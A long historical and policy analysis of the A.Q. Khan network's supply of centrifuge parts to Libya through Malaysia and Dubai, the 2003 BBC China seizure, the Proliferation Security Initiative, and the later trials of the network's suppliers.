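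Gotthard Lerch, a German living in Switzerland, had worked for Leybold Heraeus, a vacuum equipment maker that had supplied several secret nuclear programmes. Tahir alleged that Lerch tried and failed to buy pipes in South Africa for the Project 1001 workshop, although Libya had already paid.

Tahir attributed the layout of that workshop to Peter Griffin, a British businessman with interests in Dubai. He said Griffin had also supplied a lathe and an Italian furnace, and had twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to use the lathe. The police had one document about Griffin, a March 2001 note, allegedly signed by him, recommending machinery for the Malaysian factory. The factory later bought one of the recommended machines. But many engineering firms use such machines, so the note doesn't establish that Griffin knew what the factory would make.

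The Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers, had the widest technical role. Friedrich Tinner had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, according to Tahir. He prepared safety valves and other centrifuge components, had several European companies make more, and arranged delivery to Dubai. His son Urs set up the Malaysian factory and supervised production there, using machines supplied by the company of his other son, Marco.

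### From a Singapore metal dealer to a Libyan crate

The factory belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a subsidiary of the Malaysian oil-services company Scomi Group. It stood in Shah Alam, outside Kuala Lumpur, and had about 30 permanent staff. Tahir had first planned to make the parts in Turkey, but in 2001 he offered the work to SCOPE, presenting it as an order for oil and gas components. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time.

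SCOPE bought its aluminium from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal dealer. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) reproduces a few of several hundred documents on these sales. Albright was the institute's president and Hinderstein had been his deputy, so the institute's reading of the documents is not independent of theirs. The documents are ordinary business correspondence. In October 2001, for example, Thorsten Heise, Bikar's representative in Singapore, faxed the parent company to ask for an urgent delivery.

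Bikar got the metal from suppliers and brokers in Europe and Russia and sold it as preforms, roughly shaped pieces like those Pakistan had bought in the 1970s. The preforms included thick tubes for the casing, the outer cylinder that holds the vacuum in which the rotor spins. SCOPE machined two casings from each tube.

Around the beginning of March 2002, SCOPE sent Heise 15 drawings that showed faults in the tubes, at Urs Tinner's request. Heise then asked a Swiss broker for a discount because about a fifth of the tubes, which came from a Russian company, were of poor quality. Tinner was apparently trying to get the parts right at that point, although he later said that he had falsified some components, and some reports date his work for the CIA to 2000 or 2001. Swiss prosecutors put the start of a formal relationship in 2003.

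Bikar's papers also link him to the business before April 2002, when police say he became SCOPE's full-time consultant. A delivery note from November 2001 names him as the contact for aluminium that SCOPE's predecessor, Prisma Wibawa, had bought for P2 motor housings. Kirag, a Swiss firm, machined the aluminium, and the finished housings went to Turkey, where another part of the network fitted the motors.

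The casings took a shorter route. SCOPE's records show four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, all to Aryash Trading. SCOPE apparently sent an earlier shipment as well. Its packing list, dated 1 August 2002, was addressed to Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai firm that Griffin is believed to have once owned, but on Urs Tinner's instructions the shipment went to another Dubai company, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. SCOPE's staff thought they were making oil and gas equipment for a customer in Dubai, and the police found no document in which SCOPE named Libya as a destination.

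Tahir sent the goods on, and on 4 October 2003 the authorities in the Italian port of Taranto seized five containers from the ship BBC China. The parts made by SCOPE were in wooden boxes that still carried its logo, so nobody in Dubai had disguised their origin. The police listed more than 25,000 parts of nine kinds, including 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps (which help to maintain the vacuum around the rotor) and crash rings.

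Those casings would have supplied little more than a fifth of the 10,000 machines. The police put SCOPE's total purchase of aluminium at 300 tonnes. Judging by the dimensions on one delivery note, a tube for two casings weighed about 80 kilograms, so 10,000 casings would have needed about 400 tonnes, not counting the aluminium for SCOPE's other products. Either SCOPE was to make casings for only part of the plant or more orders would have followed, though the police described the contract as a one-off.

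### SCOPE's defence

The police accepted that SCOPE's managers had believed they were making general industrial parts. The company's parts resembled components used in petrochemical plants and water treatment, and they did not make up a complete centrifuge. Malaysia's nuclear licensing board looked at photographs of the seized parts and said they could belong to many mechanical devices. The police reasoned that if specialists could not identify the parts, a machine shop could hardly have done so.

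Urs Tinner's behaviour also suggests that SCOPE's managers did not know what the components were for. He took back his drawings whenever a component was finished and deleted the copies on SCOPE's computers, saying that he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk and his own personnel file. He would have had less need to do this if the managers had known. The boxes also carried SCOPE's logo, which a company knowingly supplying a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to use. Albright and Hinderstein thought that the owners seemed unaware of the components' purpose.

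But the police overstated how ordinary the business was. They wrote that the aluminium was not controlled, which may be true of the two common grades they named. But Bikar's invoice of June 2002, addressed to Urs Tinner at SCOPE, also lists tubes of a stronger alloy for P1 rotors. Such tubes are on the nuclear dual-use lists and usually need an export licence. Another Malaysian company near SCOPE made the rotors. The IAEA's August 2004 report on Libya mentions P1 rotor cylinders in shipments from a foreign supplier, which may have been these. The invoice does not show that anyone at SCOPE except Tinner understood what the tubes were for.

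The argument from appearance is also weaker than it sounds. The licensing board judged photographs of separate pieces and said it would need to see more of the assembly. SCOPE made 14 kinds of part from Tinner's drawings, and an engineer with all those drawings would have had better evidence than the board did. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list also names both centrifuge casings and molecular pumps.

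The investigation was also politically awkward because the prime minister's son, Kamaluddin Abdullah, controlled Scomi Group with two other investors. According to Dawn, sentences in the published report had been blanked out with correction fluid. These are reasons for a second inquiry, but they are not evidence that the managers knew. The documents firmly establish Urs Tinner's role, and they make SCOPE's ignorance plausible but do not prove it.

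### Why the goods passed

Whether SCOPE knew or suspected what the components were for made little difference under Malaysian law. The country's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover the seized components, so SCOPE needed no licence to export them and had no legal reason to ask who would use them. Tahir and Urs Tinner never declared the use, and SCOPE had a commercial reason not to press them because the order paid well. A catch-all control would have made it risky for SCOPE to ignore warning signs, though it would not have caught an exporter who suspected nothing.

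The police also argued that SCOPE had not broken the NPT because the treaty does not control centrifuge components. That is a poor reading of the treaty, since Article III.2, which bound Malaysia, covers equipment especially designed for producing nuclear material. But Malaysia had not turned that obligation into a licensing rule for such parts, so SCOPE had no licence to apply for.

Dubai's weakness was different, because the network only needed to store and ship goods there. In a free zone, traders can store, repack and re-export goods without paying import duty. Customs officers collect nothing on these goods, so they have little reason to open the boxes, and a port that depends on re-exports benefits from moving them quickly. The United Arab Emirates had no general export-control law until 2007. The Malaysian police did not say whether SCOPE's boxes passed through a free zone, but the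 network clearly had little fear of inspection in Dubai. It kept Libya's undelivered equipment there in the 1990s and shipped used centrifuges through the port to Iran. Tahir claimed that he also sent Alguadis's electrical equipment to Libya through Dubai, two weeks after the seizure at Taranto.

Singapore was a gap as well. Its law on strategic goods took effect only in January 2003, after Bikar had invoiced the rotor tubes.

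Weak laws in Asia and the Gulf explain only part of the trade, as the Malaysian police pointed out. Most of the middlemen came from Europe, and Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa all belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group by the time Libya placed its large order. Those governments had export controls, but they could apply them only to deals they recognised for what they were. Albright and Hinderstein found that even after the network was exposed, some prosecutors did not know what foreign investigators had learned about their own citizens.

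## The seizure of the BBC China and the Proliferation Security Initiative

Governments had used licensing rules and diplomatic requests against Pakistan's buyers, but these can only stop goods before they leave. Once a cargo is at sea, a government needs to know which ship is carrying it and have a legal ground for seizing it. In December 2002 the United States knew which ship it was looking for but had no legal ground for seizing the cargo.

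### The So San

Kerr's *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles* reports that American intelligence had tracked the freighter So San since shortly after it left North Korea. On 9 December 2002, Spanish warships stopped it in the Arabian Sea at Washington's request. The ship flew no flag, and its name was obscured. The boarding party found 15 complete Scud ballistic missiles, 15 warheads and missile fuel hidden on board.

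The boarding itself was lawful. On the high seas, normally only a ship's flag state, the country that registered it, has authority over it, but a warship may board a ship that appears to have no nationality. North Korea's register listed no ship of that name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018), a briefing for the US Congress.

Keeping the missiles was harder to justify. Yemen protested that it had bought them for its own defence and promised not to pass them on. It had twice told the United States that it would stop buying North Korean missiles, but it said this contract predated those assurances. No treaty forbade the sale. A state at war may seize military goods on their way to its enemy, but ASIL's *Boarding of North Korean Vessel on the High Seas*, a legal analysis, pointed out that neither the United States nor Spain was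 at war with any country connected with the cargo.

White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said that Washington lacked "clear authority to seize the shipment". He also suggested that Yemen's help against terrorism had influenced the decision to release the ship, so the law may not have been the only reason. The United States released the ship after telephone calls between Vice President Dick Cheney and Yemen's president, and Yemen's official news agency reported that the missiles arrived on 14 December.

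A year later the Madrid newspaper El Mundo, citing unnamed NATO sources, alleged that the missiles had ended up in Libya because of a decision made in Washington. Drago (2003) reports in *U.S. Should Explain Libya Missile Shipment* that a spokesman for Spain's defence ministry said the United States should explain this publicly. The allegation conflicts with Yemen's promise to keep the missiles.

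### An agreement to use existing powers

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in Kraków on 31 May 2003. The So San was its catalyst, according to Arms Control Today's *The Proliferation Security Initiative*. Ten countries joined the United States at the start, among them Spain, Germany and Italy. On 4 September the eleven countries announced their Statement of Interdiction Principles in Paris, and the White House welcomed it the same day in its *Statement on Proliferation Security Initiative* (2003). John Bolton, then under secretary of state for arms control, described the PSI to Arms Control Today as a "political arrangement" and an "activity".

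Under the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles*, participants pledge to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and related materials to and from states and groups "of proliferation concern". There is no list of these states, so the participants in each operation decide which ones qualify, and political interests can influence their decision. Boese's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* (2008) pointed out that Washington regarded the PSI as a tool against Iran, North Korea and Syria but not against India or Pakistan, although both had run covert nuclear procurement networks.

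Participants are expected to act differently depending on where the cargo is. A participant whose port or airfield serves as a transshipment point should inspect suspect ships and aircraft there and seize any forbidden cargo. It should also stop and search suspect ships in its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, and in its contiguous zone, the next 12 miles, if it has declared one. It can require ships to accept a search as a condition of entering port. It should order suspect aircraft in its airspace to land for inspection, or refuse them permission to fly over.

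On the high seas, a participant may search ships that fly its own flag. To search a ship flying another participant's flag, it needs that state's consent, which the state has agreed only to "seriously consider" giving. Participants also promise to share intelligence quickly and to strengthen their laws where necessary. All of these actions are subject to national and international law.

Officials look for any available legal ground to open a suspicious container, such as a false manifest or a breach of customs rules. They sometimes compare this to a police officer stopping a suspicious driver for a broken tail-light. The method works best in port, where the ship is fully under local law.

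To speed up consent at sea, the United States signed ship-boarding agreements with eleven flag states between 2004 and 2010. The agreements typically give the flag state two hours to refuse a boarding. The first three, with Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, were the most useful because these countries have the three largest shipping registers by tonnage. Many owners register their ships there to save tax or avoid regulation. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2012 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which estimated that ships under such flags accounted for more than 70 per cent of reported sea transfers of destabilising arms, dual-use goods and narcotics over two decades.

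A right to board a ship does not always include a right to keep its cargo, which was Washington's problem with the So San. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the PSI would clearly have changed the outcome. The initiative also does not cover government ships and aircraft. The New York Times reported in 2002 that a Pakistani air force C-130 had picked up missiles in North Korea that summer, and no PSI participant could have lawfully intercepted the plane.

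The PSI has no secretariat or budget of its own, and its participants are not legally obliged to cooperate. A group of experts from 21 countries plans the exercises. American agencies pay for their part with money from other programmes, and Congress allowed the Defense Department to spend $4 million this way for the 2017 fiscal year.

New legal powers have come from outside the Initiative. A 2005 protocol to a convention on maritime safety requires its parties to make transporting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons a crime, and allows ships to be boarded with the flag state's consent. The UN Security Council has also ordered states to intercept certain cargoes going to or from North Korea. In 2004, American drafts of Resolution 1540 called on states to "interdict" weapons-related shipments if necessary, but China objected to the word, and the Council adopted a milder phrase about cooperating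 to prevent illicit trafficking.

### Five containers at Taranto

In late September 2003, a few weeks after the Paris meeting, American and British intelligence services learned that a freighter bound for Libya was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts. Senior American officials gave this account at the end of the year, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand*. The ship, the BBC China, had picked up the cargo in Dubai.

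The BBC China belonged to a German company and flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, which did not sign a boarding agreement until 2010. But the Americans did not need one, because they asked the German government and the shipping company for help. Deutsche Welle's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* named the owner as BBC Chartering and Logistic of Hamburg and repeated a newspaper report that the company had been extremely cooperative. Shortly after the ship left the Suez Canal, when it was less than two days from Libya, the company had it change course for Taranto in southern Italy.

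The BBC China docked at Taranto on 4 October. According to one account in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload, and American military trucks took the containers to a guarded warehouse nearby. The ship's manifest did not list the centrifuge parts. The ship's owner had ordered it into a port where Italian officials had authority over it, so nobody had to stop it at sea.

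The officials knew the container numbers, which suggests that they had a source inside the network or access to its shipping papers. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later attributed the interdiction to "operational daring", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006). Customs officers working from the papers alone would have had no reason to pick out these five containers.

The cargo came from the Malaysian factory SCOPE. Early press reports exaggerated its contents. Mail & Guardian's *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004) described "thousands of centrifuges", but the list published by the Royal Malaysia Police contains only nine kinds of aluminium component and no rotors. The quantities were also uneven, with 2,208 casings and 10,549 positioners but only 608 top spacers and 400 clamp holders. If each centrifuge needs at least one of everything on the list,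 the containers held full sets of these nine parts for at most 400 machines, though earlier deliveries may have supplied some of the missing parts.

American officials valued the cargo at tens of millions of dollars, but SCOPE's entire contract was worth only about $3.4 million. The officials may have meant the price Libya was paying Khan's network, or the cost of making the same parts legally elsewhere. Otherwise, their figure is probably too high.

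The intelligence was precise, but it missed some goods. According to the Malaysian police, B.S.A. Tahir, the Dubai businessman who organised the shipment, claimed that the same ship had carried aluminium castings and a dynamo from his Turkish supplier Gunas Jireh, and that the authorities had let these through. The police called this "surprising" and wrote that the action against the ship should be viewed with scepticism. They had a motive to cast doubt on the seizure, because it had embarrassed a Malaysian company, and Tahir was their only source.

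The IAEA reported that a shipment of centrifuge components reached Libya in March 2004 after escaping the attention of the authorities that had seized the BBC China's cargo, according to a Reuters story in Business Recorder, which traced the goods to Turkey. Libya had already renounced its programme by then, and it promptly told the inspectors about the shipment.

This may have been Jireh's consignment. However, the Malaysian report, published in February, implies that his goods had already arrived, so two separate shipments may have been missed. Either way, the missed goods were apparently Turkish and the seized ones Malaysian. This would fit a source close to SCOPE, who would have known what the factory had packed but not necessarily what the Turkish workshops were sending. One candidate is Urs Tinner, the factory's Swiss consultant, whose formal relationship with the CIA began in 2003,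 according to Swiss prosecutors.

The seizure stayed secret for almost three months. On 10 November, CIA and MI6 officers told the head of Malaysia's Special Branch about it and asked for help with Tahir. The public learned of it on 31 December, when the State Department confirmed a report in the Wall Street Journal.

### The dispute over credit

The State Department's spokesman attributed the seizure to the PSI on the day he confirmed it, saying it showed that the initiative was "robust" and "producing results". In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, said that the PSI had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. Bolton repeated the claim several times that year.

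John Wolf, who had been the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure, contradicted them in May 2005. According to Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, Wolf called the operation "separate" from the PSI and said it had grown out of earlier efforts to track Khan's network. A foreign official who knew the operation agreed, saying it was "in the spirit of PSI, but it was not a PSI operation".

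Rice, by then secretary of state, changed her wording within a week of Wolf's interview. On 27 May she still called the seizure a very important success of the PSI and wrongly said the cargo came from North Korea. On 31 May she said only that the PSI had provided the "framework for action". Her spokesman said that other efforts had contributed and that the PSI had been at an early stage.

Wolf's account is more convincing than the original claim. The network was under investigation well before the PSI existed, and the intelligence, the owner's consent and Italy's authority to search a ship in its own port did not depend on the PSI's principles. Germany had stopped suspicious shipments in transit before 2003. The PSI may have helped a little, because German, Italian and American officials had spent the summer discussing this kind of operation and probably knew whom to call.

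Stephen Rademaker, another assistant secretary of state, argued that when several PSI countries take part in an interdiction, it is impossible to say whether it was a PSI interdiction, and that any such success is a success for the initiative. But if nobody can tell, his colleagues had no basis for citing the BBC China seizure as proof that the PSI worked. A month before Wolf's interview, Cirincione and Williams (2005), in *Putting PSI into Perspective*, had sensibly called the PSI "a good program that has been puffed up out of proportion".

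The claim of credit mattered partly because officials attached a second one to it, that the seizure had persuaded Libya to disarm.

### Libya's decision to disarm

In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Bolton said that the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in the decision. The White House thought only that it may have been a factor, according to the Mail & Guardian.

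Libya had been holding secret talks about its weapons for six months before the seizure, so the seizure cannot be why it began negotiating. The talks began around the time of the American-led invasion of Iraq, which may have frightened the Libyan leader, Muammar Qadhafi. Libya also had an economic motive. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after a settlement over the Lockerbie bombing, but the United States kept its own, which shut American oil companies out of Libya.

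Yet the talks did not stop the purchases. SCOPE made its last recorded shipment to Dubai in August 2003, and the BBC China was carrying parts to Libya half a year into the talks. Qadhafi had evidently not yet decided to give up the centrifuges, or wanted to keep them to bargain with. Paula DeSutter, the assistant secretary of state for verification, said that Libya let the first Americans into the country and made its admissions after the seizure.

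Bolton suggested how the seizure might have had this effect, even though the goods were replaceable. It convinced Qadhafi, he said, "that we knew what he was doing". A government negotiating over its weapons can offer to give up some and conceal the rest, but once the Americans had the casings, Libya could hardly hope to conceal a centrifuge programme. It must also have realised that its supplier's operation was no longer secret.

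Libya was also still years from making weapons material, so it was giving up less than the size of its order suggests. The seizure probably made Libya's admission earlier and fuller. Bolton's stronger claim, that the seizure may have decided the matter, holds only if the talks would have failed without it, and the sequence of events does not show that. The officials who made the claim were also defending their own programme.

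### Later interdictions

American officials have since claimed many successes but described few, giving totals without names, dates or routes. In May 2005 Rice spoke of 11 successful efforts with ten partners in nine months. A year later Robert Joseph, Bolton's successor at the State Department, counted roughly two dozen between April 2005 and April 2006, and in July 2006 he said that the PSI had played a key role in stopping more than 30 shipments.

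The fullest public account dates from a conference in Washington in May 2008, at which the US government described five cases. Boese summarised them:

| Date | Cargo and destination | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers for Iran's heavy-water reactor programme | After an American tip, a European government refused the export licence |
| November 2006 | Chromium-nickel steel plates for Iran, usable in missiles | A third country stopped the plates and returned them |
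| February 2007 | American equipment for testing missile parts, for Syria | Port authorities inspected and seized it after a tip, and sent it back to the United States |
| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate, an ingredient for rocket fuel, for Iran | The shipment was detoured to an Asian port, whose government returned it |
| June 2007 | Suspected missile cargo on a Syrian flight from North Korea | A country refused permission to fly over, and the flight did not take place |

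In all five operations, officials used licensing, port inspections and control of airspace rather than boarding ships at sea. At least two of the operations began with American intelligence. The Syrian order for test equipment closely resembled the business of Khan's network, since a foreign firm acted as intermediary in buying the eight vibration test systems and eight humidity chambers.

The PSI's contribution is harder to determine. Four of the transactions broke national export rules or UN resolutions, and Boese concluded that nobody can know whether the governments would have stopped them without the PSI. At a briefing in June 2008, an American official defined a PSI success as any case in which "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". That definition includes cases in which the PSI played no part.

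Secrecy makes the problem worse. Governments say, reasonably, that publicity would expose their sources, and participants even keep some operations secret from one another. A US official would not tell Arms Control Today whether anyone had used the first six boarding agreements to intercept a ship. The Nautilus Institute (2011) complained that governments seldom attribute interdictions to a particular programme and mix the PSI with Security Council resolutions in whatever way suits them legally.

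Even a reliable count of interdictions would be ambiguous, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The number could rise because trafficking had increased or because intelligence had improved, and it could fall because traffickers had given up. Denmark's ambassador in Washington claimed in 2005 that missile shipments had fallen significantly since the PSI began, but he gave no figures to support this.

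### Members and absentees

The number of states endorsing the Proliferation Security Initiative rose from 11 in 2003 to about 60 by 2005, more than 90 by 2008 and 116 by November 2024, according to the initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024). It was still 116 in June 2026. The list includes Malaysia, where Khan's network made parts for Libya, and the United Arab Emirates, where it repacked them. Libya and Yemen are also on the list.

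Endorsement, however, is only a political commitment to the principles, and each state decides how much it then does. Russia joined in 2004 and sat in the group that plans the exercises, but it is not on the 2024 list.

China has never joined the PSI. *China Won't Sign On To PSI* (Lanfranco, 2005) reports that in September 2005 its senior arms control official, Zhang Yan, cited doubts about the legality of interdictions. SIPRI's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* records China's concern that some activities might not conform with international law, or at least might lack its authorisation, and adds that scholars had voiced similar concerns. The initiative's principles partly address this, since participants promise to act only within the law. The objection is stronger when applied to participants' discretion to decide who is "of proliferation concern", a judgement that in practice has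 followed American policy.

China's absence from the PSI leaves a large gap. The initiative relies on port states and flag states, so a cargo that goes directly from a Chinese port to its buyer on a Chinese ship may never come under the authority of a participating government. India, Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt have not endorsed the PSI's principles either. Egypt runs the Suez Canal, and the Congressional Research Service notes that passage through the tightly regulated canal may give authorities an opportunity to delay a suspect ship.

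### Exercises, laws and the problem of measurement

Auditors have criticised the PSI's management since its early years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in a classified 2006 report that the agencies involved set clear policies and performance indicators. Congress endorsed the recommendation in a law the next year. In November 2008, GAO's *Nonproliferation* found that the agencies had taken some steps but needed to do more.

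An interagency group then adopted two guidance documents, in 2010 and 2011, and GAO eventually marked as implemented a recommendation that included work on indicators. The next audit, GAO's *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2012), found that the agencies now had policies and procedures but still needed to take steps to measure results. Nine years after the PSI began, the US government could not show what it had achieved.

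Defenders reply that the initiative should not be judged by its number of operations, which Rademaker called a "bizarre measure of success." The officials at the 2008 briefing said its value lay in participants' growing ability to act, alone and together. As evidence they usually cited the eight boarding agreements that existed then and 35 exercises involving more than 70 countries. Wolf, who had denied the PSI credit for the BBC China, also thought it could make interdiction easier and raise the price of proliferation.

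The exercises have continued. Experts from 26 countries joined one in Tokyo in December 2025, according to AIDN's *APER Joint Statement*. In June 2026, more than sixty civilian officials, customs and police officers, and soldiers from 13 countries met in Oslo, according to INSS's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026). They studied regional cases and how traffickers hide the end user. They also discussed what to do with seized cargo and spent a day working through invented scenarios that required them to coordinate within their own governments and across borders.

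This is useful practice. At Taranto, officials from several countries had less than two weeks between the first intelligence and the ship's arrival. Officials who already know their counterparts abroad will lose less time, and those who have worked out which law allows them to open a container are less likely to let it through.

The reply has weaknesses, though. Exercises show that governments are making an effort, but not that they stop more shipments. Officials also adopted this standard rather late. In 2004 they willingly judged the PSI by a single operation, and they began to object to counting operations after others had disputed that one. The most favourable insider assessment, National Institute Press' *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2009), has a similar limitation. It presents the PSI as a model for future international collaboration, and it draws on its authors' experience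 as senior American officials in the initiative's early years and on interviews with others who ran it.

Changes in national law would be better evidence, because outsiders can check them by comparing what a port authority may seize now with what it had to release before. But it would still be hard to credit the PSI with a new statute, because Resolution 1540 requires every state to have such laws, whether or not it has endorsed the PSI's principles.

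## Trials of Khan's suppliers and the laws that followed

American and British intelligence officers had followed Khan's business for more than three years before they had the BBC China diverted in October 2003. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret reporting for the government, noted in April 2000 that somebody was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya, and that Khan was linked to it. By March 2002 the committee knew that he worked through associates in Dubai and had a factory in Malaysia. The two governments let the trade continue for fifteen months after the committee concluded in July 2002 that his network was central to Libya's nuclear weapons programme.

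### Watching and waiting

The day after Khan confessed on television, the CIA's director, Tenet (2004), said in a speech, *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, that "our spies penetrated the network". He said the work had taken several years and had exposed front companies, finances and factories on three continents. He did not say who the spies were. The best-documented sources are the Tinners, the Swiss engineers who worked for Khan. At a Swiss court hearing in 2012, Friedrich Tinner said he had made the first contact with the CIA himself, according to Albright and Rietz, who attended and described it in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*. The family's contract with a CIA front company, Big Black River Technologies, was dated 18 June 2003 and brought them a million dollars. If their work began then, the reports of 2000 must have come from somebody else or from intercepted messages.

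An agency that finds an illicit procurement network must choose between stopping a shipment early and waiting to learn more. A seizure keeps the goods from the buyer but warns the sellers, who can change companies and routes, and the agency may then lose track of the other customers. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, quotes Tenet's memoir on the case for waiting, which was that the CIA wanted to remove the network "root and branch" so that it could not grow back. Tobey writes that the agency tried to avoid the choice by watching Khan so closely that he could do little harm.

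It did not fully succeed, because Libya received its weapon-design documents and the first large deliveries of P2 parts while the agencies watched. The parts did limited damage without rotors. The documents were a more serious loss, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

In 2001 American analysts moved their earliest date for a Libyan bomb from 2015 to 2007, which also gave the agencies a reason to hurry. A presidential commission later found the new date unrealistic. Its chapter on Libya, *Case Study*, explains that analysts had equated buying equipment with being able to use it. Waiting was therefore less dangerous than the agencies had reason to think when they chose to wait.

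In *Fallout*, the journalists Collins and Frantz argue that the United States acted too late. Their criticism is most convincing for the period after July 2002, when the agencies knew the seller, the factory and the customer. In 2000 the agencies knew much less, and a seizure would probably have deprived Khan of one shipment but left his partners in Dubai free to continue.

The years of watching produced evidence strong enough to show Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. Khan was a national hero, so the Americans presented his sales as a betrayal of Pakistan. On 25 September 2003, in a New York hotel suite, Tenet showed Musharraf drawings that should have been locked in a vault in Islamabad. Musharraf said he would take care of it, but Khan did not confess until more than four months later. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Libya's dramatic disclosures forced a reluctant Musharraf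 to act. He pardoned Khan soon after the confession, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*.

Despite this surveillance, most of the enrichment plant Libya had ordered was still intact eleven months after the BBC China's diversion. South African police found it at an engineering works in Vanderbijlpark in September 2004, according to the Mail & Guardian (2006). The newspaper also reported an alleged text message, sent after the seizure, reading "the bird must be destroyed, feathers and all".

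### The cases in court

Albright and Rietz estimate that the network involved more than 50 key people. Courts convicted seven of the main participants for exports or manufacturing. All seven pleaded guilty except Henk Slebos, the Dutch trader.

| Person | Country | Charge | Outcome | Time from offence to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Netherlands | Obtaining enrichment secrets | Four years in his absence (1983); overturned on appeal | About 8 years after he left the country |
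| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | None | Confession and pardon (2004), then house arrest | No judgment |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | None | Four years' detention without trial | No judgment |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Aiding Libya's weapons programme | Guilty plea (2012); two years, suspended | 9 years after the last offence |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | Same | Guilty plea (2012); 50 months, already served | 9 years |
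| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | Same | Guilty plea (2012); 41 months, already served | 9 years |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Arms and export offences for Libya, 1999–2003 | Guilty plea (2008); five and a half years, no further prison | 5 years after the last offence |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Manufacture, export and forgery for Libya and Pakistan, 1994–2003 | Guilty plea (2007); 18 years, all suspended, and three years' supervision | 4 years after the last offence, about 12 after the first |
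| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Nuclear and weapons-control offences | Guilty plea (2008); 13 years, suspended | More than 4 years after the Libyan work ended |
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands | Unlicensed exports to Pakistan, 1999–2002 | Convicted (2005); on appeal (2009), 18 months, 6 suspended | 3 years to the first judgment, 7 to the appeal |

Albright and Rietz put Marco Tinner's prison sentence at 2.4 years, while Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail* puts it at 41 months, or about 3.4 years. The longer figure fits the custody dates in the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011), so 2.4 is probably a mistake for 3.4.

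Wisser, a German engineer living in South Africa, had supplied Khan's business with equipment for both Pakistan and Libya. According to the National Prosecuting Authority (2007), he admitted making three autoclaves (heated pressure vessels) for Pakistan in 1994 and 1995, and forging order forms to get vacuum equipment. For Libya, he had dealt in a flow-forming machine, which can shape thin-walled tubes such as rotors, and built systems for the centrifuge plant. He also gave up €2.8 million and 6 million rand. Geiges, his Swiss co-accused, was gravely ill with cancer. He agreed to testify in other proceedings and to surrender cash frozen in Switzerland, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear trial* (2008).

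Slebos's offences were more modest. He shipped graphite, bearings, pressure gauges, O-rings and the chemical triethanolamine without a licence to Pakistan's Institute for Industrial Automation, which many believed to be buying for Khan's laboratory (Slijper, 2005, *Key Khan network middleman convicted*). Slebos admitted the shipments but denied that they were illegal (AFP, 2005). By then he had been trading with Khan for more than 25 years, and Hibbs (2006) writes in *The Unmaking of a Nuclear Smuggler* that the damage was already done.

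Urs and Marco Tinner and Tahir spent the longest time in custody, although the brothers had helped the CIA and nobody had charged Tahir. In February 2004 the Malaysian police named seven alleged middlemen from Europe and Turkey (Arab News, 2004). One was already dead, and courts later convicted three, Lerch and two of the Tinners. Albright and Rietz also name several people who were never prosecuted, among them Peter Griffin, SCOPE's directors and the former head of Bikar Metal Asia. In January 2009 the US State Department imposed sanctions, which require no trial, on Khan, Tahir and others, including the chief executive of SCOPE's parent company. It lifted the sanctions on the chief executive in 2011.

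### Why the sentences were short

Some of the laws were weak. Malaysia had no export offence that covered Tahir's conduct, so it held him under an internal security law. Swiss prosecutors had also investigated the Tinners for money laundering, but the time limit ran out. In the Netherlands, even the prosecution had asked for only 18 months in prison for Slebos, according to Dawn's *Khan's friend jailed for nuclear exports* (2005).

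Lerch faced a heavy sentence under German law, up to fifteen years in prison, according to JURIST's *Nuclear secrets trial begins for German engineer* (2006), and prosecutors said he had received about $34 million. His lawyers complained that the court had forbidden them to take notes on secret files and had not made clear whether they could use the contents. The Mannheim court then stopped the trial because prosecutors and investigators held documents "about which the court knew nothing", according to the Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes*. BASIC's *You rang, Dr Khan?* gives another reason: the judges had thrown out Tahir's testimony about Lerch's pay. Both problems may have contributed.

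At the second trial, in Stuttgart, Lerch confessed to helping design and produce the pipe systems. He paid the German state €3.5 million, supposedly everything he had earned. Prosecutors had first alleged about eight times that amount. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reports that Germany could not show that he had knowingly taken part in Libya's weapons programme.

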